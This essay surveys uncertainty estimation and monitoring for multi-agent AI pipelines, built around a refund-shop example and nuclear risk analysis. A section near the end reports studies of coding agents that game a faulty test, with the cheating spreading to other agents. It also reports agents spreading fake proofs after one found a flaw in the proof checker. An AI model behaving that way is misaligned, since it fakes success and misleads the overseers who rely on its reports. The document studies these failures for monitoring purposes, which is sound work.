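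Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups, without using the answers. Its average AUROC was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The gain in AUROC is modest, and a monitor using either method would make many mistakes.

Comparing answers still has an advantage when different readings lead to the same action. If the customer had ordered two identical pairs at $40, the entropy over readings would be 1 bit, but the refund would be the same under either reading. Nahum and colleagues call this "latent ambiguity" and note that it may matter later in a conversation. For a shop that only has to decide how much to refund, the answer-based score of zero is correct. The shop could use the list of readings to notice the ambiguity, then look up the price under each reading in its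 order database instead of relying on the model's answers.

### Suggested answers and larger models

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks the question again. Mentioning one of several right answers should not change the probabilities of the others, but a suggestion may sway a model that is unsure which answer is right. Suppose a model first gives 30 days and 60 days equal probability, then 95% of the time repeats whichever answer is in its prompt. The model's first and second answers share 0.71 bits of information, and Yadkori and colleagues use this kind of dependence to place a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty.

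In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some whose answers changed randomly each time. The model copied a suggested answer only when the question had a fixed answer. They then used suggestions to classify a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's uncertainty about words in real text as epistemic or aleatory. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, against at most 0.56 for the model's entropy alone. The method's results were close to chance on Pythia, another family of models.

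These methods can detect ignorance that makes a model less confident in its answer. A model that still gives 60 days a 99% probability after reading "30 days" shows no dependence on the suggestion, whether 60 days is right or wrong.

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth to decide which words a small model could have predicted with more knowledge. If the small model is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" but the larger one is confident, they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable and both models are unsure, so they call the uncertainty aleatory.

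They then trained a probe on the small model's activations to predict these labels without running the larger model. For LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on Wikipedia articles and 0.82 on computer code, which it had not seen in training. The single model's activations therefore contained information that the entropy formula leaves out. But the high figures come from an easier version of the task that excluded borderline cases. When those were included, the accuracy of a probe for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter models fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

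The labels are imperfect because anything missing from the larger model's knowledge is labeled aleatory. The main tests also covered only words for which the small model's predictions were uncertain, so they provide little evidence about confident mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a similar probe in 2026. For the larger public models in their study, disagreement between models ranked texts by estimated missing knowledge better than the probe did. But an operator would need several models to measure disagreement and only one to use a probe.

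### Tests that mix the sources of uncertainty

Researchers have mostly tested uncertainty scores on clear questions with one right answer, where a model's uncertainty usually reflects missing knowledge. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) showed that existing scores work well on these questions but perform close to randomly on ambiguous ones.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions to examine the sources of uncertainty separately. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits so much context that nobody could answer it without clarification, and only a request for clarification counted as correct.

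They applied 16 methods of scoring uncertainty to five models, of which only GPT-4.1 was proprietary. They measured how much the average quality of the answers improves when an operator rejects the most uncertain ones, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. On questions with one right answer, the methods scored between 0.448 and 0.644. On questions with several right answers, every method did worse, and the best scored 0.429. The model's stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262. With all three kinds of question mixed, the methods scored between 0.308 and 0.426.

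A score that drops this far is unreliable for a monitor whose cases come from mixed sources. Disagreement between samples may mean that the model does not know the answer or that several answers are acceptable. For example, agent 1 could summarize a complaint correctly in many ways, and some of these summaries might differ in substance without affecting the refund. The models in this test are well behind those of late 2026, but better models alone would not remove this ambiguity, because a well-informed model can also vary its answers when several are right.

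One practical response is to estimate ambiguity separately, which avoids having to divide a single score into two parts that add up to it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that standard error predictors treat ambiguous questions as likely errors. It proposes predicting ambiguity first, then using the result to adjust the uncertainty score or to choose between specialised error predictors. Matsnev's household agents similarly rated the completeness of a request separately from their confidence in the next action.

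### Does the two-way split fit interactive agents?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) challenge the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty most directly, in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. They argue that researchers use conflicting definitions, that estimates of the two kinds overlap in practice, and that the labels lose their meaning once an agent can gather information.

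In the earlier coin example, two measures of epistemic uncertainty moved in opposite directions. Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar conflict over aleatory uncertainty. If an analyst fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains no matter how much data is collected. This error is aleatory under one definition, because no straight line can remove it, but epistemic under another, because a curve could.

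Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of methods for estimating aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlations between the two estimates were between 0.8 and 0.999, so they contained almost the same information. The aleatory estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be an epistemic task.

The customer with two pairs of headphones illustrates the argument about interaction. If the agent has only her message, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, which is therefore aleatory. But the agent can ask her, which makes it epistemic. If she does not remember and the agent stops there, the uncertainty becomes aleatory again until the agent considers checking the serial number. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen did for engineering, that the modeller chooses the label.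 They would prefer research on incomplete requests, on which follow-up questions to ask, and on explaining in words which possibilities remain and what information would decide between them.

One reply is that the labels should change when the available information does, as they do under the working definition. Two analysts who accept the same frame can agree on the labels at every point in the conversation. This answers the claim that the labels contradict themselves, but it means a monitor cannot label an output permanently and has to reassess the uncertainty after each step.

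Other researchers accept the criticism and use more categories. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in choosing the output. These correspond roughly to the headphones, the outdated policy and the jacket, though the gap in the policy case is in the shop's index as well as in the model. None of the three categories covers the stale order record, where the fault is in a tool. Lin and colleagues keep the aleatory and epistemic categories and add three more for agents: tools and environments, errors accumulated over earlier steps, and communication between agents. The longer list makes it easier to match a failure to a response, but one failure can belong to several categories.

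Papamarkou and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Lin and colleagues, make a more ambitious proposal that keeps to probability theory throughout the pipeline. Each component would report a probability distribution, and a coordinating layer would combine these distributions consistently. Lin and colleagues found no agent system that implements this design.

Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the two older terms are useful for describing what a method is for, and for choosing training data, provided that authors define them. They also prefer numbers to verbal explanations when another program will read the result, as a runtime monitor does.

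The evidence about overlapping estimates is harder to answer. Specifying the frame clarifies what a monitor should measure, but does not make an existing score measure it. To measure it, an operator needs past cases with known outcomes. The shop could add the customers' replies to a sample of old headphone requests, rerun them, and count how many wrong refunds became right. That count would directly measure how much the replies reduce failures, even if the model's output doesn't show why the model was uncertain.

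## When several agents share the same ignorance

In the refund pipeline, agent 4 reviews agent 3's decisions before the shop pays. If each agent gets one case in ten wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a wrong refund gets past both in one case in a hundred. There are two reasons to expect a higher figure. The shop may be unsure how often its agents err, and a single cause, such as an outdated policy page, may mislead both. Nuclear analysts treat these problems separately because more data can solve only the first.

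### One estimate for two agents

Suppose that agents 3 and 4 run on the same model, and that the shop has a single set of records from which to estimate how often the model misjudges a refund. Call this unknown rate p, and assume for now that the agents err independently once p is fixed. The chance that both err is then p². Since the shop does not know p, it has to average p² over its belief:

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

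Unless the shop knows p exactly, the chance that both agents err is larger than E[p]², the product of the two average error rates. Under the shop's initial belief about the failure rate, Beta(1, 9), the chance is about 0.0182 rather than 0.0100. After the shop checks 90 more runs, its belief becomes Beta(10, 90) and the chance falls to 0.0109.

The chance that both agents err rises because one unknown rate governs both, as with the ten errors in a row in the earlier example. The effect grows with the number of agents. Under Beta(1, 9), three agents all err with probability 0.0045, which is 4.5 times the 0.001 obtained by multiplying their average error rates. If the three agents vote, the majority is wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the shop knew that p was 10%.

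Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and nuclear analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. The correlation is between the analyst's estimates, so it can exist even if the components don't affect each other. Drouin and colleagues explain how to include it in a Monte Carlo simulation. On each pass, the program draws one failure rate and uses it for every component whose estimate came from the same data. Drawing a separate rate for each component would wrongly let a low rate for one offset a high rate for another.

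### Why a reactor estimate rose 286-fold

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014) measured the effect of the state-of-knowledge correlation on the estimated frequency of a rare accident at a common type of Korean reactor. In this accident, high-pressure coolant bursts into a low-pressure system. The most likely route requires two identical valves in a row to rupture and a relief valve to stay shut. Existing risk assessments multiplied the average rupture rates, which gave 1.8 accidents per billion reactor-years. Including the correlation raised that to about 506 per billion, or 286 times as many. With failure data from a US source instead, the same correction raised the estimate by a factor of only 4.3.

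The formula above explains the difference. Dividing it by E[p]² gives the factor by which the correction raises the estimate for two components:

E[p²] / E[p]² = 1 + (standard deviation / mean)²

The Korean assessments used a lognormal distribution for the rupture rate with an error factor of 50, meaning that the 95th percentile was 50 times the median. Its standard deviation is about 17 times its mean, so the correction factor is about 286. The US data came with a gamma distribution, whose standard deviation was only 1.8 times its mean, which gives a correction factor of 4.3. A lognormal distribution with the same error factor as that gamma distribution, 18.8, would have given about 24. The correction factor therefore depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail as well as on its width.

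The figure of 286 is weak evidence about real valves because it follows almost entirely from an assumed error factor. The choice of data also mattered more than the correction. Estimates from the two sources differed by a factor of about 1,400 before the correction and 92,000 after it.

For a whole plant, the effect is usually small. In *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, surveyed several assessments and found that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. Choi's *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (2017) gives two reasons: many accident sequences contribute to the total, and plants collect their own data on important components, so fewer estimates depend on a shared source. Drouin and colleagues still warn that analysts often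 discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency is below a cutoff, and may lose one that matters if they do this before correcting for the correlation.

An agent pipeline is more like the two valves than the whole plant, because it has few components, they often run on the same model, and a new pipeline has few records.

### An objection to the correction

Wilson and Hunt (2000), in *Problems with correlated data*, argued that risk analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated, and that the correction is too conservative even when they apply it as intended. They recommended treating the estimates as uncorrelated, which they considered more realistic and still conservative.

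If one unknown rate governs both components, the inequality is a mathematical fact. But two components can share a data source without sharing a rate. A distribution of valve rupture rates may describe real differences among valves, as in Kaplan and Garrick's records of similar plants. If each valve has its own rate, and the distribution describes only how valves differ, a high rate for one indicates nothing about the other. Multiplying the averages is then correct. Intermediate cases are possible too. If the two rates have a correlation of ρ and the same mean and variance, the chance that both components fail is

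E[p₁p₂] = E[p]² + ρ Var(p)

With the shop's initial belief and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.0141. Two copies of one model doing the same job on the same kind of case should have a ρ close to 1. For agents 3 and 4 it may be lower, because deciding on a refund and reviewing a decision are different tasks, and a model may be better at one than the other. Wilson and Hunt's objection is therefore a good reason to ask whether the components have the same rate, but not to drop the correction for identical agents.

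### A shared cause

The United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". For example, two pumps might fail together because the same crew serviced both wrongly. Analysts look for groups of components that could fail this way, which usually share a manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. The NRC cautions that uncertainty about how to model such groups can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

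Suppose a second shop knows that each of its agents errs on exactly 10% of refunds. On 1% of refunds, both agents read an outdated policy page and both err. On the other 99% they err independently, each at a rate of about 9.1%. The chance that both err is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909² ≈ 0.0182

The first shop calculated the same 1.82% from its uncertainty about p, so more data can change its figure. If it checks 90 more runs and finds 9 errors, the figure falls to 1.09%. The second shop already knows its error rate, so its figure stays at 1.82% until somebody fixes the policy page. Each agent's error rate then drops to 9.1%, and both err on 0.83% of refunds.

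More data closes the gap between E[p²] and E[p]², but it no more makes double mistakes rarer than it does single ones.

Either shop can detect a shared cause by counting the refunds on which both agents err. In 10,000 refunds, independent agents with 10% error rates would both err on about 100, and the second shop's agents would both err on about 182. To get this count, staff have to check the refunds that agent 4 approved as well as those it flagged.

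A pipeline can have both a shared estimate and a shared cause of failure, and correcting for one does not correct for the other. Drouin and colleagues point out that the two can also affect different groups of components. All pumps of one type in a plant may share an estimate, while only the pumps in one system share a cause of failure. According to EPRI, the common-cause term often contributes more to the total risk than the shared estimate does.

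An agent and a reviewer that run on the same weights share any false belief the model acquired in training. The shop also estimates both agents' error rates from the same scarce records.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Several studies suggest that different models often make the same mistakes, which would limit how much a reviewer from another provider can help.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

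Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the set of 71 models, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of one model in a pair raised it by more than 5 percentage points. An operator who replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore have fewer mistakes but more overlap in those that remain.

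This kind of agreement matters when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's. If both are wrong, the comparison reveals a problem only when their answers differ, so at 60% agreement it would flag two in five of the cases that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the marker was wrong.

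Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but excluding the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the average correlation. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

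Part of this correlation comes from chance in the events themselves rather than from shared ignorance. If three perfect forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have an error of −0.7. Their errors would be perfectly correlated across questions, though none of them lacked any available knowledge. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

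In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more recent systems on a task closer to agent 4's. A rubric judge scores a text against stated criteria, much as agent 4 checks a refund against a policy. One of the judges, Jev, works like a classifier and returns probabilities for the permitted scores without writing any text. The others were low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. One might expect such different designs to make different mistakes.

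Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong score in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated about 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong score to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 95%. The pattern was weaker for a second classifier-like judge, with 87% repeated against 48% expected.

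This limits a common monitoring design in which a cheap judge settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The cheap judge never passes on its confident errors, and the expensive judge would have repeated most of them. With Jev as the cheap judge, this design cut costs on most of the test sets. But when the fallback was a low-priced model, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with confidence thresholds chosen in hindsight. Having several judges vote showed no clear gain over using the best one alone.

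However, some of these errors may be defensible. Where several people had rated the same text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases the raters disagreed about. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI judges resemble one another than that they share false beliefs.

### How much agreement to expect

Two models may fail the same question because it is hard, just as two students may both fail the hardest exam question without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to studies of correlated errors. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used. Their analysis used a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the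 excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

The same thing can happen with refunds, as in the earlier example where the pipeline got 18% wrong on orders with several similar items and 2% wrong on the others, and the two groups were equally common. If two agents have these error rates and err independently within each group, both err on (0.18² + 0.02²) / 2 = 1.64% of refunds, whereas multiplying their overall 10% error rates would give 1%. An analyst who ignored the type of order would conclude that the agents had a common weakness. The arithmetic is the same as for the state-of-knowledge correlation, but here the error rate varies between refunds instead of being unknown.

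A question's difficulty is hard to measure without a varied set of models. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them looked like noise, because the analysis treated any question they all missed as a hard one. As the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, correlations among OpenAI's models appeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. They conclude that some of the excess agreement on the larger leaderboard is real, because the models formed clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in different subjects. On the smaller leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

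What the shop should buy depends on whether two agents fail because the case is hard or because they learned the same mistake, although it loses the same amount of money either way. If a customer's message is ambiguous, a reviewing model from another company will interpret it no more reliably. If both agents learned the same false rule in training, a model without that rule could correct them. The shop can test this by having a different model review the same old cases and counting how many additional mistakes it catches.

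### Mistakes that spread during a run

Agents that fail independently when working alone can start to fail together when they read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test.

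Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents all used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lower-priced models.

If four agents each cheated 7% of the time, independently of one another, all four would cheat in about one of every 42,000 attempts. But if the first agent cheats 7% of the time, the system accepts its work, and each of the other three copies it with a probability of 94%, all four cheat in about 6% of attempts. Testing many more agents alone would give an operator a more precise estimate of the 7%, but it wouldn't show how often all four cheat together.

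Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Agents may take acceptance as permission to cheat, while the code itself shows them how. Vaid's results fit both explanations, because changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, but most copied it even when it was labeled rejected.

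Warnings worked best early, before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no such label, and 82% if it did. Passing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% did, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

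How far a mistake spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a higher-priced model in the same family as Luna, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheat. The technology news site tbreak reports that researchers there set 100 agents to work on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Some of the other agents audited the fakes and complained about them.

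The refund pipeline would face the equivalent risk if agent 3 could read earlier decisions as examples. One wrongly approved jacket refund could then lead to more, even though no fact about the policy was missing.

### What a vote or a second opinion can remove

In a pipeline with a reviewer, the shop pays a wrong refund in a fraction p × m of cases, where p is agent 3's error rate and m is the share of those errors that agent 4 approves. If the agents err independently, m equals agent 4's ordinary error rate, so two 10% error rates give 1%. If agent 4 instead approves 60% of agent 3's errors, the shop pays a wrong refund in 6% of cases.

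The shop can estimate m by having staff find refunds that agent 3 got wrong and counting how many agent 4 approved. With 100 such refunds, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Mistakes that staff invent for the test are a poor substitute, because agent 4 may easily spot errors that agent 3 would never make.

A majority vote among copies of one model removes some of the mistakes that vary from run to run, as in the jacket example, but it doesn't remove mistakes with a shared cause. If the second shop took the majority decision of three such agents, it would be wrong on about 3.3% of refunds. Adding more agents would bring the error rate closer to 1%, the share of refunds with an outdated policy page, but never below it.

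Review by the same model can do more than a vote, because the reviewer has a different task. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents that copied them. It could do so because the rule was in the agents' instructions and the violation was visible in the code, so the cheating did not come from ignorance. Same-model review can also catch a refund that exceeds the price of the order, if the reviewer can see both numbers. But it is unlikely to correct a falsehood that the model learned in training, since the reviewer learned it too.

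A different model can correct beliefs of that kind when its own training did not produce them. Evidence from leaderboards and rubric judges suggests this happens less often than one would expect from models made by different companies, especially for confident errors. A different model that reads the same outdated policy page will also probably approve the same refund. To catch that mistake, agent 4 needs information agent 3 did not have, such as the date the shop last changed its policy. With that date, even a reviewer built on the same model could notice that the page was too old.

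## How uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a run

Agents that work in parallel can make the same mistake because they share a source. When agents work in sequence, each builds on the previous agent's output, so one early guess can determine what all the later agents do. The uncertainty behind that guess may no longer be visible by the time the pipeline acts on it.

### How a guess becomes a fact

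Suppose agent 1 reads "the headphones" and considers both pairs equally likely. It tells agent 2 that the customer wants a refund for the $120 pair. Agent 2 finds that pair in the order, and agent 3 confirms that the policy covers it and approves $120. Agents 2 and 3 can rightly be almost certain about their own work. If a monitor averaged confidence over the steps, the two confident steps would partly offset the doubtful one.

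Xia and colleagues define uncertainty propagation as an uncertainty signal crossing a boundary where its scope, form, user or purpose changes. They describe each signal by what it is about, what it is used for, where it is recorded, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Agent 1's 50% is about what the customer meant. If a later component mistook it for the chance that the order lookup had failed, the component might repeat the lookup and get the same pair. Xia and colleagues also point out that human review cannot restore a signal that the software has lost. An employee who saw only agent 3's summary would have no reason to question the $120.

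The classification of the uncertainty changes along with the signal. For agent 1, uncertainty about which pair the customer meant is epistemic if the agent can ask her. Agent 3 receives only a statement about the $120 pair, so its modelling frame has no variable for which pair she meant, and the uncertainty is neither epistemic nor aleatory in that frame.

Whether the uncertainty from the stale order record counts as aleatory or epistemic depends on whether one considers the agent or the pipeline. To agent 2, the error is random noise, but the pipeline could send a second query. Suppose the shop has already refunded the order, and 4% of replies are stale and show it as unrefunded. If the pipeline pays only when two replies both show the order as unrefunded, and replies are stale independently of each other, the chance of a second refund falls from 4% to 0.16%. If both queries go to the same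 lagging copy, the chance stays at 4%.

A monitor should therefore label uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory based on what information the whole pipeline could obtain, because the monitor may be able to trigger a query that agent 2 would not make. To select that query, the monitor also needs a record of what each agent was unsure about.

### Separating new uncertainty from inherited uncertainty

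Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty about each decision into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier steps. Let x be the task and yₜ the decision at step t. Then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, the entropy that remains when all the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the extrinsic uncertainty, which measures how much the earlier decisions reveal about this one, with one term for each earlier step.

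If agent 1 picks a pair at random and agent 3 always refunds the pair it is given, the refund amount has 1 bit of entropy, all of it inherited from agent 1. For the jacket, agent 1 has nothing to guess, and agent 3's 70/30 split adds 0.88 bits at its own step. If the payment always follows agent 3's decision, the payment step inherits those 0.88 bits.

The split therefore shows where uncertainty entered the run, not whether anyone can reduce it. Duan and colleagues describe the inherited part as "knowledge uncertainty" because it disappears once the earlier decisions are known. But a monitor can usually read those decisions in the log already. Learning that agent 1 chose the $120 pair removes all doubt about what agent 3 will refund, but doesn't clarify what the customer meant. The inherited part can come from ambiguity, a missing fact or random sampling.

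Calculating the sum exactly would mean exploring every possible path through the task. Duan and colleagues instead sample several candidate decisions at each step, pick one at random and continue from there until the run ends. They repeat this to get several complete runs. To estimate how much uncertainty each step passes on, they use a simple comparison of the text of its candidate actions, and treat similar candidates as a sign that the step passes on little.

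This shortcut makes the method practical, but it leaves out whether the later decision would change with the earlier candidates, which is part of what the formula measures. The estimate depends instead on how much those candidates vary. With two identical pairs at $40, agent 1's candidates might name different items, and the method would count uncertainty as inherited even though the refund was the same. Duan and colleagues found that inherited uncertainty usually made up most of the total after the first few steps. Some of that growth may come from the method itself, which adds a term for every earlier step.

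The tests covered five models, the newest from 2025. On Linux tasks, the score's average AUROC for predicting success was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best single-step score averaged over the run. On questions that required several searches, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the part of the score inherited from earlier steps lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, so that part does improve the predictions. The advantage over simple averaging is still small for the amount of computation required. With the default settings of ten runs and ten candidates per step, the method generates 100 decisions for every step of an ordinary run.

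The method is hard to apply to the refund pipeline for two reasons. A live pipeline cannot repeat a payment ten times to measure how much the results vary, so the sampling would have to stop before the payment or take place in a copy of the system. The method also assumes that tools always give the same reply after the same sequence of decisions. The order service breaks this assumption whenever a query reaches the lagging copy, so the formula has no term for the uncertainty behind the double refund.

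*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes the simpler approach of training a calibration model on features of the confidence signals over a whole run, without modeling how uncertainty propagates between steps. Its related-work section credits UProp and an earlier method, SAUP, as the first to model this propagation, but notes that neither had open-source code to compare against.

### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

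Multiplying the confidence of each step can give a wrong estimate of the chance that a run succeeds, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example.

Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do. In one version, both steps succeed if a single fair coin lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. In another version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The same confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

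The missing information is how the steps depend on each other. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example, the correlation ρ is 1 in the first version and −1 in the second. If agents 2 and 3 each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time if their outcomes are independent, and 85.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.5.

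Positive correlation between failures makes a sequence of steps more reliable than the product of the steps' success rates. The failures tend to fall in the same runs, which leaves more runs where every step succeeds. Correlation also makes a reviewer less useful, because the reviewer is more likely to fail when the other agent does, and so to let a wrong refund through.

For longer runs, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough, but the chain rule of probability gives an exact result. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t succeeds. If the run succeeds only when all T steps do, then

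Pr(run succeeds) = Pr(Y₁ = 1) × Pr(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × Pr(Y_T = 1 | Y₁ = … = Y_T₋₁ = 1)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the coin example, the factors are 1/2 and 1 in the first version and 1/2 and 0 in the second. A monitor can multiply these conditional probabilities, but an agent's stated confidence in a step may not be one of them. For example, agent 3 may be 95% sure of its decision without considering whether agent 1 chose the right pair.

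Small risks accumulate over a run even when the estimated probabilities are correct. If each step has a 2% chance of failing when all earlier steps have succeeded, a 50-step run succeeds only about 36% of the time.

Overconfidence also accumulates over the steps. If an agent claims 95% at each of ten steps but the correct conditional probability is 90%, the product of its claims is 60%, while the real success rate is 35%. Overconfidence makes the product too high, whereas positive correlation between steps makes it too low. Lin and colleagues compared the two effects on chains of four unrelated questions. The average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the only condition where the errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence inflated the estimate by 0.468, while correlation had an effect of 0.048. For those chains, reducing the agent's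 overconfidence would have helped far more than modelling the dependence between steps, but the experiment was designed to remove most of the ways steps could affect each other.

The chain rule also requires a decision about what counts as a successful step. If agent 1 picks the wrong headphones and agent 2 looks them up correctly, agent 2 has met its own goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. The product of conditional probabilities then gives the run's probability of success without further assumptions, but nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed.

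Many agents can also repair a mistake, so one failed step does not always doom the run. Lin and colleagues describe a model by Tran-Truong and Le (2026) that allows for this by treating a run as a series of moves between states. For example, suppose that at each step an agent that is on track finishes correctly with probability 0.2, goes off track with probability 0.1 and otherwise carries on. An agent that is off track recovers with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays off track. The chances of eventual success, r_on and r_off, satisfy

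r_on = 0.2 + 0.7 r_on + 0.1 r_off
r_off = 0.3 r_on + 0.5 r_off

The solution is 5/6 for an agent on track and 1/2 for one off track. A model like this needs only a few probabilities, but it assumes that the current state is all that matters. It also requires a monitor that can tell when an agent is off track, which is difficult when the mistake is a plausible guess about headphones.

### What happened in runs of up to 50 steps

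Lin and colleagues measured these effects on real runs. At each step they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed at the whole task, and compared its answers with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Two models answered questions that required searching, with a limit of six steps. Two others carried out household tasks in a simulation called ALFWorld, with a limit of 50.

| Model and task | Which ranked successful runs higher (AUROC) | Early gap | Late gap |
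|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | Stated confidence, 0.591 against 0.562 | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | Stated confidence; the step count scored 0.495 | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | Step count, 0.755 against 0.533 | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | Step count, 0.768 against 0.293 | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

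The gaps are the stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

Stated confidence did not consistently rank runs better than the step count. It did so for Gemini, but its small lead for Qwen2.5 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the household tasks it was clearly worse, and for Llama it was much worse than chance, so a monitor that relied on it would have done worse than one that ignored it. The step count did well on these tasks because successful runs tended to finish early, while failing ones continued towards the step limit. It does not show what went wrong, but recording it takes very little computation, and a monitor that needs more should at least improve on it.

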